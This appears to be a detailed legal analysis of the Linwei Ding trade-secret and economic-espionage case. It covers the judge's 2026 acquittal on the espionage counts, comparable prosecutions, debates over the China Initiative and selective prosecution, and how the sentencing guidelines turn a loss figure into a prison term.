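The government's position is stronger for some documents than for others. A complete chip specification is valuable largely because it is complete, so it makes sense to treat the whole document as the secret. The defence has a better case with a presentation that mixes published diagrams with a few internal figures. It is hard to judge how much this objection matters without knowing which 15 secrets the jury marked.

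### The order of 29 June 2026

Ding had asked for an acquittal and for a new trial, and Chhabria had to apply a different test to each request. When considering an acquittal, a judge must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. The judge has more freedom when considering a new trial, because he may weigh the evidence and assess the witnesses himself. He can order one if he thinks the verdict may be a serious miscarriage of justice.

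On 29 June Chhabria refused both requests on the theft counts, two weeks after rejecting a separate complaint about jury selection. According to MLex, he wrote that the government had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets. To deny an acquittal, he only had to find the evidence sufficient, so this finding went well beyond what the law required. It also answered Fondo's claim that the jury would have to speculate about Ding's intentions.

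For the 2022 uploads, which Ding made before the Zhisuan project began, his intent to benefit himself is the stronger basis for conviction, and it is sufficient on its own.

In his 20 August ruling, which again left the theft convictions in place, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Section 1832 does not require a thief to have a good plan or to be able to carry it out.

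## Why the judge threw out the economic-espionage convictions

Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that he intended the thefts to benefit the Chinese state or knew that they would, which economic espionage requires. They had shown that he took Google's secrets to benefit himself and his start-up, but almost all their evidence about benefiting the Chinese state came from the autumn of 2023, months after the charged thefts had ended in April.

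### What counts as a benefit to a foreign government

Section 1831 applies to someone who takes a trade secret "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit" a foreign government, instrumentality or agent (University of Iowa, *18 U.S.C. § 1831. Economic espionage*). Either intent or knowledge is enough, so an engineer who steals a design purely for money is guilty if he knows that a state-owned company will benefit from the theft. But the benefit must come from the offence itself. If he also does separate, honest work for a Chinese ministry, that work does not make the theft espionage.

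The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction that federal judges in California can follow, defines a foreign instrumentality as an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, manages or dominates. A foreign agent is someone such as an officer, employee or representative of a foreign government. Several of the bodies Ding dealt with in late 2023, such as the state-owned Lingang Group, would probably count as foreign instrumentalities. Rongshu and Zhisuan were private start-ups and would not, unless prosecutors could show that the state sponsored or controlled them.

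### The ruling of June 2025

Before the trial, Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts. He rejected their argument that a foreign government must have sponsored or coordinated the theft, because the statute's text does not require this.

The Ninth Circuit's model instruction doesn't fully match that ruling. According to its comment, judges should give the instruction when there is evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity," a phrase the court took from its 2017 decision in Walter Liew's appeal. But the comment is only guidance on when to give the instruction. The instruction itself has two elements, the taking of the trade secret and the defendant's intent or knowledge about the foreign benefit, and neither includes sponsorship.

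Ding's lawyers also argued that he could not have committed economic espionage without disclosing the secrets to someone. Chhabria disagreed, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. He noted that the legislative history mentions reputational, strategic and tactical benefits, and that section 1832 requires an intended economic benefit while section 1831 requires only a benefit. On this reading, a government could benefit from a stolen secret it never saw, for example by renting time on a supercomputer that a private company had built using the secret.

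Finally, the defence argued that the indictment did not adequately allege that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria found that a plan to provide services directly to government bodies was enough, and an internal Zhisuan memo described marketing to and talking with public universities and municipal governments. He was more sceptical of two other theories, that Ding knew about China's AI initiatives and that he wanted to advance the country's AI goals. The idea that Ding meant to benefit the People's Republic, "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing, seems dubious," he wrote.

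He added that those theories would work only if prosecutors proved an expected benefit to the government, not just to "China as a country" or to Ding. The distinction matters because almost any successful Chinese AI company helps the country catch up in AI. If that were enough, stealing a useful AI secret for any company in China would be economic espionage, and the requirement that the theft benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent would mean very little.

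The counts survived in 2025 even though the memo appears to be the one Ding's company produced on 14 December 2023, eight months after the last charged upload. When a defendant asks for a dismissal, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they describe a crime. Prosecutors still had about seven months before the trial to respond to the judge's doubts about Ding's intent.

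### The gap between the thefts and the evidence

The timing problem can be set out as an argument in five steps:

1. A person commits economic espionage only if he has the required intent or knowledge when he takes the secret. If he later decides to help a foreign government with it, he does not change the nature of the earlier theft.
2. The uploads that prosecutors charged took place between 1 June 2022 and 17 April 2023.
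3. The earliest evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dates from September 2023, at least 137 days after the last of those uploads.
4. Prosecutors did not identify any direct evidence that he was thinking about such bodies in April 2023 or before.
5. The jury could therefore find the necessary intent only by reasoning backwards from the autumn, and it had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt.

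A jury may infer what a defendant intended when he acted from what he did later. If a clerk copies a customer list in April and sells it to a competitor in May, a jury could reasonably conclude that he meant to sell it when he copied it. The inference weakens as more time passes, and weakens further if something happened in between that could explain the later conduct.

Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023, after three private venture capital firms had declined to invest, and then needed money and customers for his own company. A founder in that position might well approach state-owned investors in the autumn even if he had not considered them in the spring.

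For the 55 documents that Ding had uploaded by the end of July 2022, the gap is at least 13 months.

### Did Ding have the plan from the start?

Prosecutors' most direct answer was that Ding had intended to work with the Chinese state all along. At the hearing on 12 May 2026, Chhabria told them they faced an "uphill battle," Courthouse News reported. Prosecutor Casey Boome pointed out that Ding had boasted in November 2023 of his relationships with Chinese instrumentalities. Boome argued that it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could find that Ding had the same thing in mind months earlier. Chhabria replied that this was "too great a leap" and asked both sides for more written arguments.

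At the second hearing, on 16 June, the prosecutor, Boome, argued for an earlier date, saying a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan "even as far back as May 2022," according to Courthouse News. Boome said the government had argued at trial that Ding was already planning to make Zhisuan successful by partnering with the Chinese government.

Boome's claim is hard to reconcile with Ding's situation in May 2022. Ding had no company and no job offer from Rongshu, and the first publicly known discussions of a supercomputer project took place the following winter. If Boome were right, Ding would have been planning a partnership between the state and his start-up before he had any visible plan for a start-up.

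A narrower version of the argument is that Ding formed the plan by March or April 2023, when Zhisuan existed as a project and he was raising money for it. This version would cover only the later uploads, but that might have been enough, since only one secret per category had to be proven. Chhabria was not persuaded. He called it a "real stretch" to conclude from what Ding did in September or October that he had the necessary intent in the spring.

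He also criticised how prosecutors had built their case. He told them they had shown a theft that ended in April and a later interest in state customers, but "you never linked his intent to work with instrumentalities with his theft."

### Was the December 2023 download another theft?

Prosecutors had a second way to connect the theft in time to the evidence of Ding's intent. When he copied the documents to his own computer in December 2023, he had already spoken to Lingang and to officials in Chongqing, and had pitched Zhisuan in Beijing. If the download was itself a theft of trade secrets, it happened in the same few weeks as the events that showed his intent.

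The text of section 1831 gives this argument some support. One paragraph lists "downloads" and "uploads" as separate acts, and another covers anyone who possesses a trade secret knowing it was stolen. The Justice Department cited both in the superseding indictment. Read literally, the law makes it a crime to download a trade secret without permission even if the same person has already copied it.

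Chhabria was unconvinced, saying in May that he did not see how transferring stolen files "to a different medium" could itself be theft. Each upload had taken different information from Google, but in December Ding copied only information he already had.

Prosecutors described the download differently at the two hearings. In May, Roland Chang called the uploads and the download "two separate instances of the same crime." In June, Molly Priedeman called them "different means of committing the same crime" and said they involved the same secrets, the same scheme and a continuing course of conduct.

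If the December download was a separate instance of the crime, the jury had to find that Ding committed it and had the required intent at the time, and it fell eight months outside the charged dates. If it was part of one continuing crime, that crime was still under way in December, and prosecutors could argue that his intent at that point was enough. Priedeman's version, the continuing crime, was more useful to the government, but it was hard to reconcile with a theft case built on uploads that ended in April. Chhabria told her, "The crime is completed," and asked, "How is downloading in December 2023 the same crime?"

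The judge's position on this point seems open to challenge, because the download changed more than the medium. Google could lock a Google Drive account, and the FBI could open it with a warrant, as it later did. A copy on a laptop would also have been easier to use in China, where the government blocks Google's services, and Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing around the same time. Even if he had already stolen the documents in April, making a portable copy in December could plausibly have harmed Google further.

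More basically, the government had not told the jury that the December download was a theft. After the verdict, the Justice Department dated the theft to between May 2022 and April 2023. Chhabria said in June, "I don't think you will convince me you presented to the jury" a theft in December. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences" during the trial by arguing that Ding intended to benefit China when he downloaded the documents.

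This objection is about fairness, since Ding's lawyers had little reason to contest a theft that nobody had accused him of, and jurors may never have discussed it. In *Chiarella v. United States*, a 1980 insider-trading case, the Supreme Court refused to uphold a conviction on a theory that prosecutors had not presented to the jury. Even if the government is right about what "downloads" covers, that principle is a serious obstacle to upholding the verdict based on the December copy.

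### The order of 20 August 2026

Chhabria held that no rational jury could have found the foreign-benefit element proved beyond a reasonable doubt. He described the case as "the rare criminal trial where the government managed to obtain a conviction" without enough evidence on an element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*).

In the key passage, which MLex quotes, the judge found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to provide trade secrets to anyone in it. He wrote that the dealings with state bodies between September and December 2023 "merely suggested" that by then Ding had developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government."

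The first two points could not have decided the case by themselves, because Chhabria had ruled in 2025 that the law requires neither government involvement nor disclosure. But they meant that prosecutors lacked the usual proof of intent to benefit a foreign government, which The Next Web says is communications, payments or a documented relationship. The jury could have inferred Ding's purpose if he had worked alongside officials in 2022 or promised a ministry a copy of Google's designs. Prosecutors had to rely on his business plans instead.

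The finding about making money raises a problem separate from timing. If Ding wanted only to profit from the state even in December 2023, treating the download as a theft might not have saved the espionage convictions.

It is also the most debatable part of the ruling. A sale normally benefits both sides, so Ding would know that a state-owned company buying a working supercomputer platform from him would benefit, whatever his reason for selling it. In 2025 Chhabria had accepted that a plan to provide services to government bodies could satisfy section 1831. The two rulings are compatible if he thought prosecutors had alleged such a plan but had not proved that the stolen secrets would bring the benefit. A start-up could, for example, sell ordinary consulting or software to a public university without using anything of Google's.

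Chhabria also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." According to Law360's summary of the order, such evidence was not enough to prove that Ding "intentionally colluded with the Chinese government." But the law does not require collusion, since a thief can intend to benefit a government without its knowledge.

The description has some bearing on intent. Prosecutors claimed that Ding had followed a plan since May 2022, and disorganised uploads are less likely to be part of a plan that old. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026), an article by two lawyers in the Daily Journal, concludes that timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to benefit a foreign government. But ineptitude is limited evidence, because many people carry out ambitious plans badly, and Ding's pitch in Beijing was ambitious.

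### The case for the jury's inference

The best argument for the jury's verdict starts with the fact that judges have little freedom to overrule juries. In *United States v. Nevils* (2010), the full Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man barred from having guns. Police had found him asleep with one gun on his lap and another against his leg. He might not have known they were there, but the court said judges should not read evidence in favour of innocence when a rational jury could read it the other way. The theory that Ding turned to the state only because private investors had rejected him is also an innocent explanation, at least of the espionage charge, so jurors were free to reject it.

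They could also have relied on what Ding knew. In the spring of 2023 and again in November, he was pitching software for managing very large groups of AI chips. Few organisations in China need such software, and many of those that do have links to the state, as did most of the names on his November list. Someone planning to sell it there might well have known in April that state bodies would be among the customers. The jury would then not have had to decide whether Ding felt any loyalty to Beijing.

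Other evidence fits the same account. The State Council's notice on AI, which Ding cited to investors in November 2023, dates from 2017, so the government's demand for computing infrastructure was public long before he took anything. A juror could also reasonably infer from Ding's application to the Shanghai talent programme that he had long wanted to help China, because people seldom write down their motives as soon as they form them.

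According to the defence, the jurors also found only 15 of 112 alleged secrets proven, which suggests that they did not simply accept whatever prosecutors told them. But they convicted on all seven espionage counts after deliberating for about three hours, and intent was the hardest issue in the case.

The knowledge argument is the strongest of these, but it depends on evidence of whom Ding expected to sell to in April. He and Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, were seeking private money for their supercomputer project that spring, and it could have succeeded without any state customers. The inference is weaker still for the 2022 uploads. *Nevils* does not allow a jury to speculate, and Chhabria had good reason to think this jury had speculated about those uploads. The spring 2023 uploads are a closer call, and another judge might have let that part of the verdict stand.

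### How prosecutors proved foreign benefit in other cases

Comparison with the case of Ji Wang, an engineer at the glass and fibre-optics company Corning, shows the timing problem most clearly. In November 2025, a jury in western New York convicted him of two counts of economic espionage, one count of attempted economic espionage, and theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage* describes the evidence.

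From 2002 to 2007, Wang worked on an $11.4 million project that Corning ran with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop optical fibres for high-powered lasers. The agency wanted laser weapons that could shoot down drones and missiles. Around 1 July 2016, Wang stole hundreds of files from the project, including manufacturing secrets. Ten days earlier, he had applied for an award from the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government programme that promised winners millions of dollars in investment. He won the award two months after the theft.

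Wang had also been negotiating since at least 2014 with Chinese government entities, which were to invest tens of millions of dollars in his fibre business and become shareholders. His business plans relied on the stolen files, and in one he submitted to a government entity, he advertised that the fibres could go on tanks.

Like Ding, Wang wanted to get rich and planned to start a company in China, but law enforcement stopped him before he could. He was convicted despite his wish for profit, which supports the argument that a thief can intend both to make money and to benefit a government. But Wang was already negotiating with the state when he stole the files, whereas Ding applied to his talent programme more than seven months after the last charged upload. Wang's investors would also have owned part of a business built on the stolen technology, a much more concrete benefit to the state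 than a name on one of Ding's slides.

In Liew's case, prosecutors could point to contracts with the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise. Liew, a California engineer, obtained DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, by recruiting people who had worked on it, and he sold the technology to companies in the group. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had made the process a priority in the early 1990s and had enlisted him to get it, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. His contracts with the group between 1998 and 2011 were worth roughly $28 million. Liew also did it for money, but his state-owned customer was paying for the stolen technology.

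A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison. The Pangang companies' trial began on 7 July 2026 in the same federal district as Ding's, after more than a decade of disputes over how to serve a summons on them and whether they had immunity. The Justice Department dropped the case six days later. Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial* reports that the trial was due to last a month. The case was dismissed "with prejudice," so prosecutors cannot bring the charges again.

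They gave no reason, so the dismissal is weak evidence about how hard it is to prove foreign benefit. It came 38 days before Ding's acquittal and had no legal effect on his case. Earlier in the same litigation, in 2021, the Ninth Circuit held that the companies had not shown they were instrumentalities under the law on sovereign immunity, which requires direct majority ownership by a foreign state. The Economic Espionage Act defines the term more broadly, so a company can be too distant from its government to claim immunity and still count as an instrumentality for an espionage charge.

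State ownership does not guarantee a conviction either. Judge Maxine Chesney, also of the Northern District of California, acquitted the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage and conspiracy after a trial without a jury, the Daily Journal reported. She gave no reasons in her one-page order. Because she also acquitted the company of conspiring to steal trade secrets, the case may have failed for reasons unrelated to the Chinese state.

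| Defendant | Link to the Chinese state | When the link existed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji Wang | Talks on state investment; application to the Thousand Talents Plan | Talks began at least two years before the theft, and he applied ten days before it | Jury convicted him in 2025 |
| Walter Liew | Contracts worth about $28 million with state-owned companies | While he was supplying the technology | Jury convicted him in 2014 |
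| Pangang Group | State ownership; the same contracts | Throughout the alleged scheme | Prosecutors dropped the case in July 2026 |
| Fujian Jinhua | State ownership | Throughout the case | Judge acquitted the company |
| Linwei Ding | Talks, pitches and an application to a talent programme | At least four and a half months after the last charged upload | Jury convicted him in January 2026; judge acquitted him in August |

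### What different charges might have changed

Prosecutors added the espionage counts eleven months after the original March 2024 indictment. Filing them sooner would not have solved the timing problem, because the gap depends on when Ding acted.

Prosecutors might have had a stronger case if the grand jury had charged espionage for a period that included December 2023, based on the download or on Ding's possession of the documents. A possession charge looks more promising, because prosecutors would not have needed to persuade Chhabria that copying a stolen file again is a new theft. They would have had to prove that Ding knowingly held stolen secrets while intending or knowing that this would benefit a state body. The existing counts also cited the possession paragraph, but only for dates ending in April.

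Prosecutors had a precedent in *United States v. Chung*, the case of a Boeing engineer who kept company documents at home. The Ninth Circuit upheld his economic espionage convictions for possessing them, relying in part on dealings with Chinese officials that went back to the 1980s. The court used his long record of helping China to infer what he intended when he later held the documents. Ding's prosecutors could have made a simpler argument of the same kind, using his meetings in November to show what he intended when he possessed the documents in December.

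Prosecutors would also have had to explain this theory to the jury and ask for a clear finding on it, perhaps with a separate question on the verdict form. Charging attempted espionage would probably have added little. An attempt charge can help when prosecutors cannot prove that the information was a trade secret, but it still requires intent to benefit the state, which was the missing element in Ding's case.

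Even with better charges, prosecutors would have had to overcome Chhabria's finding that Ding wanted only to make money from the government. They would have needed evidence more like that against Wang, such as a proposal to a state investor based on Google's documents. Ding's talks with Lingang might eventually have led to such a proposal. But the FBI searched his home the day before his flight to Beijing, and waiting for stronger evidence would have meant letting him leave with the documents.

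## Whether Ding was prosecuted because of his ties to China

At a hearing on 8 April 2025, nine months before the trial, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to *Ex-Google Engineer Unlikely To Beat AI Trade Secrets Charges* (Eslinger, 2025). He still indicated that he would probably let the espionage charges go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googler's AI Trade Secrets Espionage Charge Centers on Intent* (2025) described him as conflicted over whether Ding's conduct amounted to espionage.

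In the remark, "the case" could mean the whole prosecution or only the espionage charges, which were the subject of the hearing. The remark also leaves open whether ethnicity mattered, because prosecutors might treat anyone who takes secrets to Shanghai more harshly than someone who takes them to Berlin, whatever the person's background. That would be a policy about China, and possibly a bad one, but not prejudice against Chinese people.

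### The argument that the prosecution was unfair

Many Silicon Valley engineers plan a start-up while still working for a large company, and The Wire China reports that Ding's lawyers presented him as one of them. He kept notes on his work, and prosecutors had no evidence that he showed the documents to anyone. An employer would normally fire or sue such a person, but Google went to the FBI, which broke down his door at dawn. Merrick Garland, then attorney general, announced the charges in person at a lawyers' conference in San Francisco, and the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* added statements from his deputy and the director of the FBI. Eleven months later prosecutors added seven counts that were more serious, on evidence of intent that the judge found too weak to support a conviction. On this view, Ding stood apart from other disloyal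 engineers because his company was in China.

Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, made a version of this argument to the jury, saying that two powerful institutions had singled him out and treated violations of workplace rules as crimes.

The complaint about workplace rules is the weakest part, because the jury convicted Ding of theft and Chhabria upheld those convictions. Planning a start-up may be common in Silicon Valley, but Ding also copied 14,000 pages and signed a false statement that he had deleted them, which is presumably uncommon.

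In his opening statement, prosecutor Casey Boome said it was not a crime to leave Google and start a business in China, or "to want to help China succeed." He said the crime was taking technology that belonged to someone else, building a business on it and offering to help a foreign government build the same thing.

Boome's answer is a good one on the theft counts, where Ding's feelings about China were irrelevant. It fits the espionage counts less well, because prosecutors relied partly on Ding's statement to a Shanghai talent programme that his platform would help China, which is close to the wish Boome had called lawful.

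Ding's lawyers seem to have made the unfairness argument mainly to the jury. When they asked Chhabria to dismiss the indictment in March 2025, MLex's *Former Google engineer moves to dismiss US indictment* (2025) does not list selective prosecution among their grounds.

### The removal of jurors of Chinese descent

After the verdict, the defence accused prosecutors of racial discrimination in jury selection. Each side in an American trial can use peremptory challenges to remove a few prospective jurors without giving a reason. In a federal felony trial, prosecutors normally have six and the defence ten. Ding's lawyers said that prosecutors had used theirs to remove people of Chinese descent and that the prosecutors' explanations were a pretext.

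The Supreme Court banned racially motivated challenges in *Batson v. Kentucky* in 1986. Courts apply the ban in three steps, which the Eighth Circuit set out in a 2025 ruling:

1. The side that objects must point to enough evidence to suggest that race was the motive.
2. The side that removed the juror must then give a reason unrelated to race.
3. The judge decides whether that reason is genuine.

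Most disputes are about the third step, because almost any reason that isn't racial satisfies the second. In *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), which a federal appeals court quotes in a ruling published by FindLaw, the Supreme Court said the judge must consider all the evidence relevant to whether the reason is a pretext. For example, a judge might ask whether prosecutors kept white jurors who had given the same answers as the people they removed.

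Chhabria ruled against Ding in June 2026. He found that prosecutors had given credible, race-neutral reasons for removing the jurors in question, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (12 June 2026). MLex does not list the reasons or say how many jurors were involved.

Without the prosecutors' reasons, outsiders can't judge how close the question was. A reason for removing jurors can be legally race-neutral and still exclude mostly one group. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), the Supreme Court let a prosecutor remove Spanish-speaking jurors because he doubted they would accept the official translation of testimony over what they heard themselves. Many of the messages in Ding's trial were in Chinese, and jurors received English translations. Prosecutors could have given a similar reason for removing someone who read Chinese, though there is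 no public account of them doing so.

The ruling is still fairly good evidence that the prosecutors' reasons were honest. Chhabria saw the jury selection, and he was unlikely to simply defer to these prosecutors, since he had voiced suspicion about the case a year earlier and would throw out half the convictions two months later. But he was ruling on why prosecutors removed particular jurors, not on whether the government should have charged Ding.

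### The China Initiative

Much of the suspicion around Ding's case comes from the China Initiative. The Justice Department launched it on 1 November 2018, during the first Trump administration, according to Kwok (2022) in *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*. The department told prosecutors to prioritise trade-secret theft, hacking and covert influence linked to China, and to develop a strategy for what it called "non-traditional collectors," such as university researchers. The initiative created no new crimes. The US attorney for Northern California, whose office later prosecuted Ding, sat on its steering committee.

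Some of the cases were plainly about espionage. A jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets. In others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for American grants. Those cases caused most of the controversy, because the alleged offence was often a false or incomplete form and prosecutors did not allege theft.

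Anming Hu was the first of the academics to go to trial. Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology expert at the University of Tennessee, had done contract research for NASA, and prosecutors accused him of concealing his work with a university in Beijing. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) reports that the FBI admitted at trial that it had watched him for two years after he refused its request to spy for the United States. The jury could not agree on any of the six counts, and the government planned to retry him, but Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him in September 2021. Varlan found no evidence that Hu had meant to deceive NASA, and noted that some of the government's evidence showed Hu making no effort to hide his work in China.

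Varlan, in Hu's case, and Chhabria, in Ding's, both entered judgments of acquittal because prosecutors had failed to prove what the defendant intended. Hu was cleared of every charge, but Ding still has seven convictions for taking documents that he had signed a promise to protect.

Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), he said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions, but that grouping cases under the initiative's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct related to China. He told reporters that he did not believe investigators had targeted professors because of their ethnicity (PBS, *U.S. drops name of Trump's China Initiative after criticism*). From then on, his division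 would supervise academic cases and consider whether a civil penalty would be enough.

Grassley (2022), a Republican senator, wrote to Olsen expressing deep concern at his decision to cancel the initiative, while the campaign group Stop AAPI Hate said that Olsen had expanded it under a new name. A year later, the law firm Dechert's *A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative's "Death" May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* found that the department had dropped the name and some of the more technical prosecutions but was still pursuing trade-secret and espionage cases against Chinese defendants. By that account, the department would have wanted to bring Ding's case under either policy.

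### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint group of investigators and prosecutors. According to Deccan Herald's *Engineer faces new US charges he stole AI secrets for companies* (2025), its purpose is to keep advanced technology from countries such as China and Russia. Unlike the China Initiative's name, its name does not single out one country, and its stated concern is technology, not universities.

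The strike force coordinated both of Ding's indictments. Olsen, who had closed the China Initiative two years earlier, cited the strike force when he announced the first indictment. The department's statement after the January 2026 verdict does not mention the strike force.

Ding's case came out of a programme that chooses its targets partly by where the technology is going. That gives Chhabria's suspicion some support, because a group set up to stop foreign governments would not have been interested in an engineer who took the same documents to a start-up in Texas. It is much weaker evidence of ethnic bias, because the strike force had a reason to care about advanced AI technology going to China regardless of who took it.

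### What the numbers can and cannot show

The Department of Justice (2021) said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of its trade-secret cases had some link to China. It had published the same two figures sixteen months earlier (Department of Justice, 2020), so they are better read as rough proportions than as an updated count.

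Critics and supporters of the initiative can both use these figures. Even-handed prosecutors would bring mostly China cases if Chinese companies and agencies were behind most such thefts, but so would prosecutors who looked for thefts mainly among people with ties to China. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many thefts took place, including those nobody investigated. The 80 percent figure also counts allegations, so it would have included Ding's case from February 2025, even if he had later been acquitted.

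Nobody agrees on which cases belong in a count of the initiative's prosecutions. APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* says there was never an official count. The department's website listed 71 prosecutions in June 2021, and the group identified 24 scientists in 23 cases, including some that the department had not listed. By November 2021 the department's page had about 40 entries for the previous two years. Roughly a dozen describe trade-secret theft or economic espionage, and about ten concern researchers, most of them accused of hiding money or positions from China. The page leaves out Hu, who had been acquitted two months earlier, so a conviction rate calculated from it would be too high.

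Comparing outcomes is more informative. In a 2018 paper, the legal scholar Andrew Kim sampled cases brought under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015, with 187 defendants. Prosecutors never proved espionage or another serious crime against 21 percent of the Chinese defendants, compared with 11 percent of those with Western names. If prosecutors demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, the two rates should be similar, so the gap suggests that they charged Chinese defendants on weaker evidence.

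The gap has other possible explanations. Kim had to infer ethnicity from names, and the gap depends on a fairly small number of people. Cases with a foreign element may also be harder to prove, because witnesses and records are abroad. The sample ends nine years before Ding's first indictment, and before the China Initiative began.

Even a clear pattern of prosecuting people with ties to China would not have been enough to get Ding's charges dismissed. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles showed that the defendant was Black in all 24 such cases their public defender's office had closed in one year. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough even to make prosecutors hand over their files. The defendants had to identify people of another race whom prosecutors could have charged with the same crime but did not. Ding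 would have had to identify an engineer who took comparable secrets, left for a country other than China or for another American company, and was never charged.

### Whether prosecutors would have charged the theft anyway

Prosecutors probably would have charged Ding even without his ties to China. The same US attorney's office charged Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project before joining Uber, and Katherine Mogal, who went from Jawbone to Fitbit. Neither case involved China. The evidence against Ding was also unusually strong, because Google's logs recorded his uploads and he had signed a false statement. The first indictment charged him only with theft.

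China may still have affected how quickly and forcefully the government acted. If Ding had been moving to a competitor in California, Google could have sued him and asked a judge to order the return of the documents. The law firm Sidley points out that companies can often take such disputes to civil court and that a criminal case is usually the hardest way to get a result. But an American court order is difficult to enforce in Shanghai, and Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing. His destination gave Google and the FBI a practical reason to hurry, as it would have with an engineer of any background.

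### Whether they would have charged espionage

Here Chhabria's suspicion is much more convincing. Economic espionage must involve a foreign government, so the choice of country is always relevant, but the law treats all foreign governments alike. If an engineer had taken the same documents, founded a company in Paris, quoted France's national AI strategy to investors and applied for a public grant, he could also have been guilty of economic espionage on the prosecution's theory, but it is hard to imagine an American prosecutor charging him with it.

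Prosecutors would reply that China is different. Olsen said in the speech ending the initiative that the Chinese government "stands apart" in the threat it poses, and the department could point to convicted intelligence officers and indicted military hackers. At Ding's trial, prosecutors questioned a foreign policy expert to show that AI is a major priority for the Chinese government, Law360 reported. That record is a sound reason to investigate a case like Ding's more closely, but it is very weak evidence of what he intended in April 2023.

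None of this shows that anyone charged Ding because he is Chinese. Prosecutors may instead have overestimated the strength of their case, which the jury then accepted. The espionage theory also predates the second Trump administration. Although the new counts came two weeks after it took office, the FBI's January 2024 search warrant, under President Biden, already cited economic espionage. Internal records might explain why prosecutors waited thirteen months to charge it, but under *Armstrong* a court would not have let Ding see them unless he first identified a comparable engineer whom prosecutors had treated differently.

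## The sentence and the appeal

When Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026, only the seven theft counts remained, each carrying up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced him to a total of 364 days in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, out of a maximum of three for this class of felony. During supervised release, a former prisoner lives in the community under a court's conditions and can be sent back to prison for breaking them. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay a fine and a little over $189,000 in restitution.

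Miller reported a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000. One of them presumably dropped or added a zero. Miller's figure is probably more reliable, since she had covered the case from the trial onwards and Business Today worked partly from a Reuters story. Either sum is small next to the maximum of $250,000 per count.

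Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. In their sentencing memo, which MLex summarised, they argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding had intended to cause one. Prosecutors relied on what the memo called an "intended-loss theory," which holds a thief responsible for the financial harm he intended, whether or not it happened. The dispute mattered because federal sentencing rules tie the recommended prison term for theft closely to a dollar figure. The figure prosecutors proposed has not been widely reported.

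### How a loss becomes a prison term

Federal judges begin with a range of months from a manual published by the United States Sentencing Commission. They must calculate the range correctly but don't have to follow it. For theft of trade secrets, the calculation in the 2025 manual, which was in force that September, works like this:

1. Start at offence level 6.
2. Add levels for the loss, using a table of dollar thresholds.
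3. Adjust for other facts. A judge adds two levels if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the country, for example, and usually subtracts two or three if he pleaded guilty.
4. Look up the final level in a second table, which gives the range in months for someone with the defendant's criminal record.

The case of Shan Shi, whom a jury convicted over documents about offshore drilling equipment, shows how much the second step can change the sentencing range. In 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered two loss figures. A loss of zero meant a range of zero to six months. The government's figure of $3 million added 16 levels and meant a range of 41 to 51 months. The judge accepted the government's method but set the loss at $1.05 million.

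The thresholds had not changed by the time Chhabria sentenced Ding. The table below applies them to a defendant with no previous convictions and no other adjustments.

| Loss | Levels added | Final level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 0 to 6 |
| $200,000 | 10 | 16 | 21 to 27 |
| $1.05 million | 14 | 20 | 33 to 41 |
| $3 million | 16 | 22 | 41 to 51 |
| $20 million | 20 | 26 | 63 to 78 |
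| $100 million | 24 | 30 | 97 to 121 |

The defence's range of zero to six months is the lowest in the sentencing table and applies to every offence level up to 8, so a two-level increase for something else would not have changed it. The number of counts also has little effect, because the manual groups seven related thefts together and uses their total loss.

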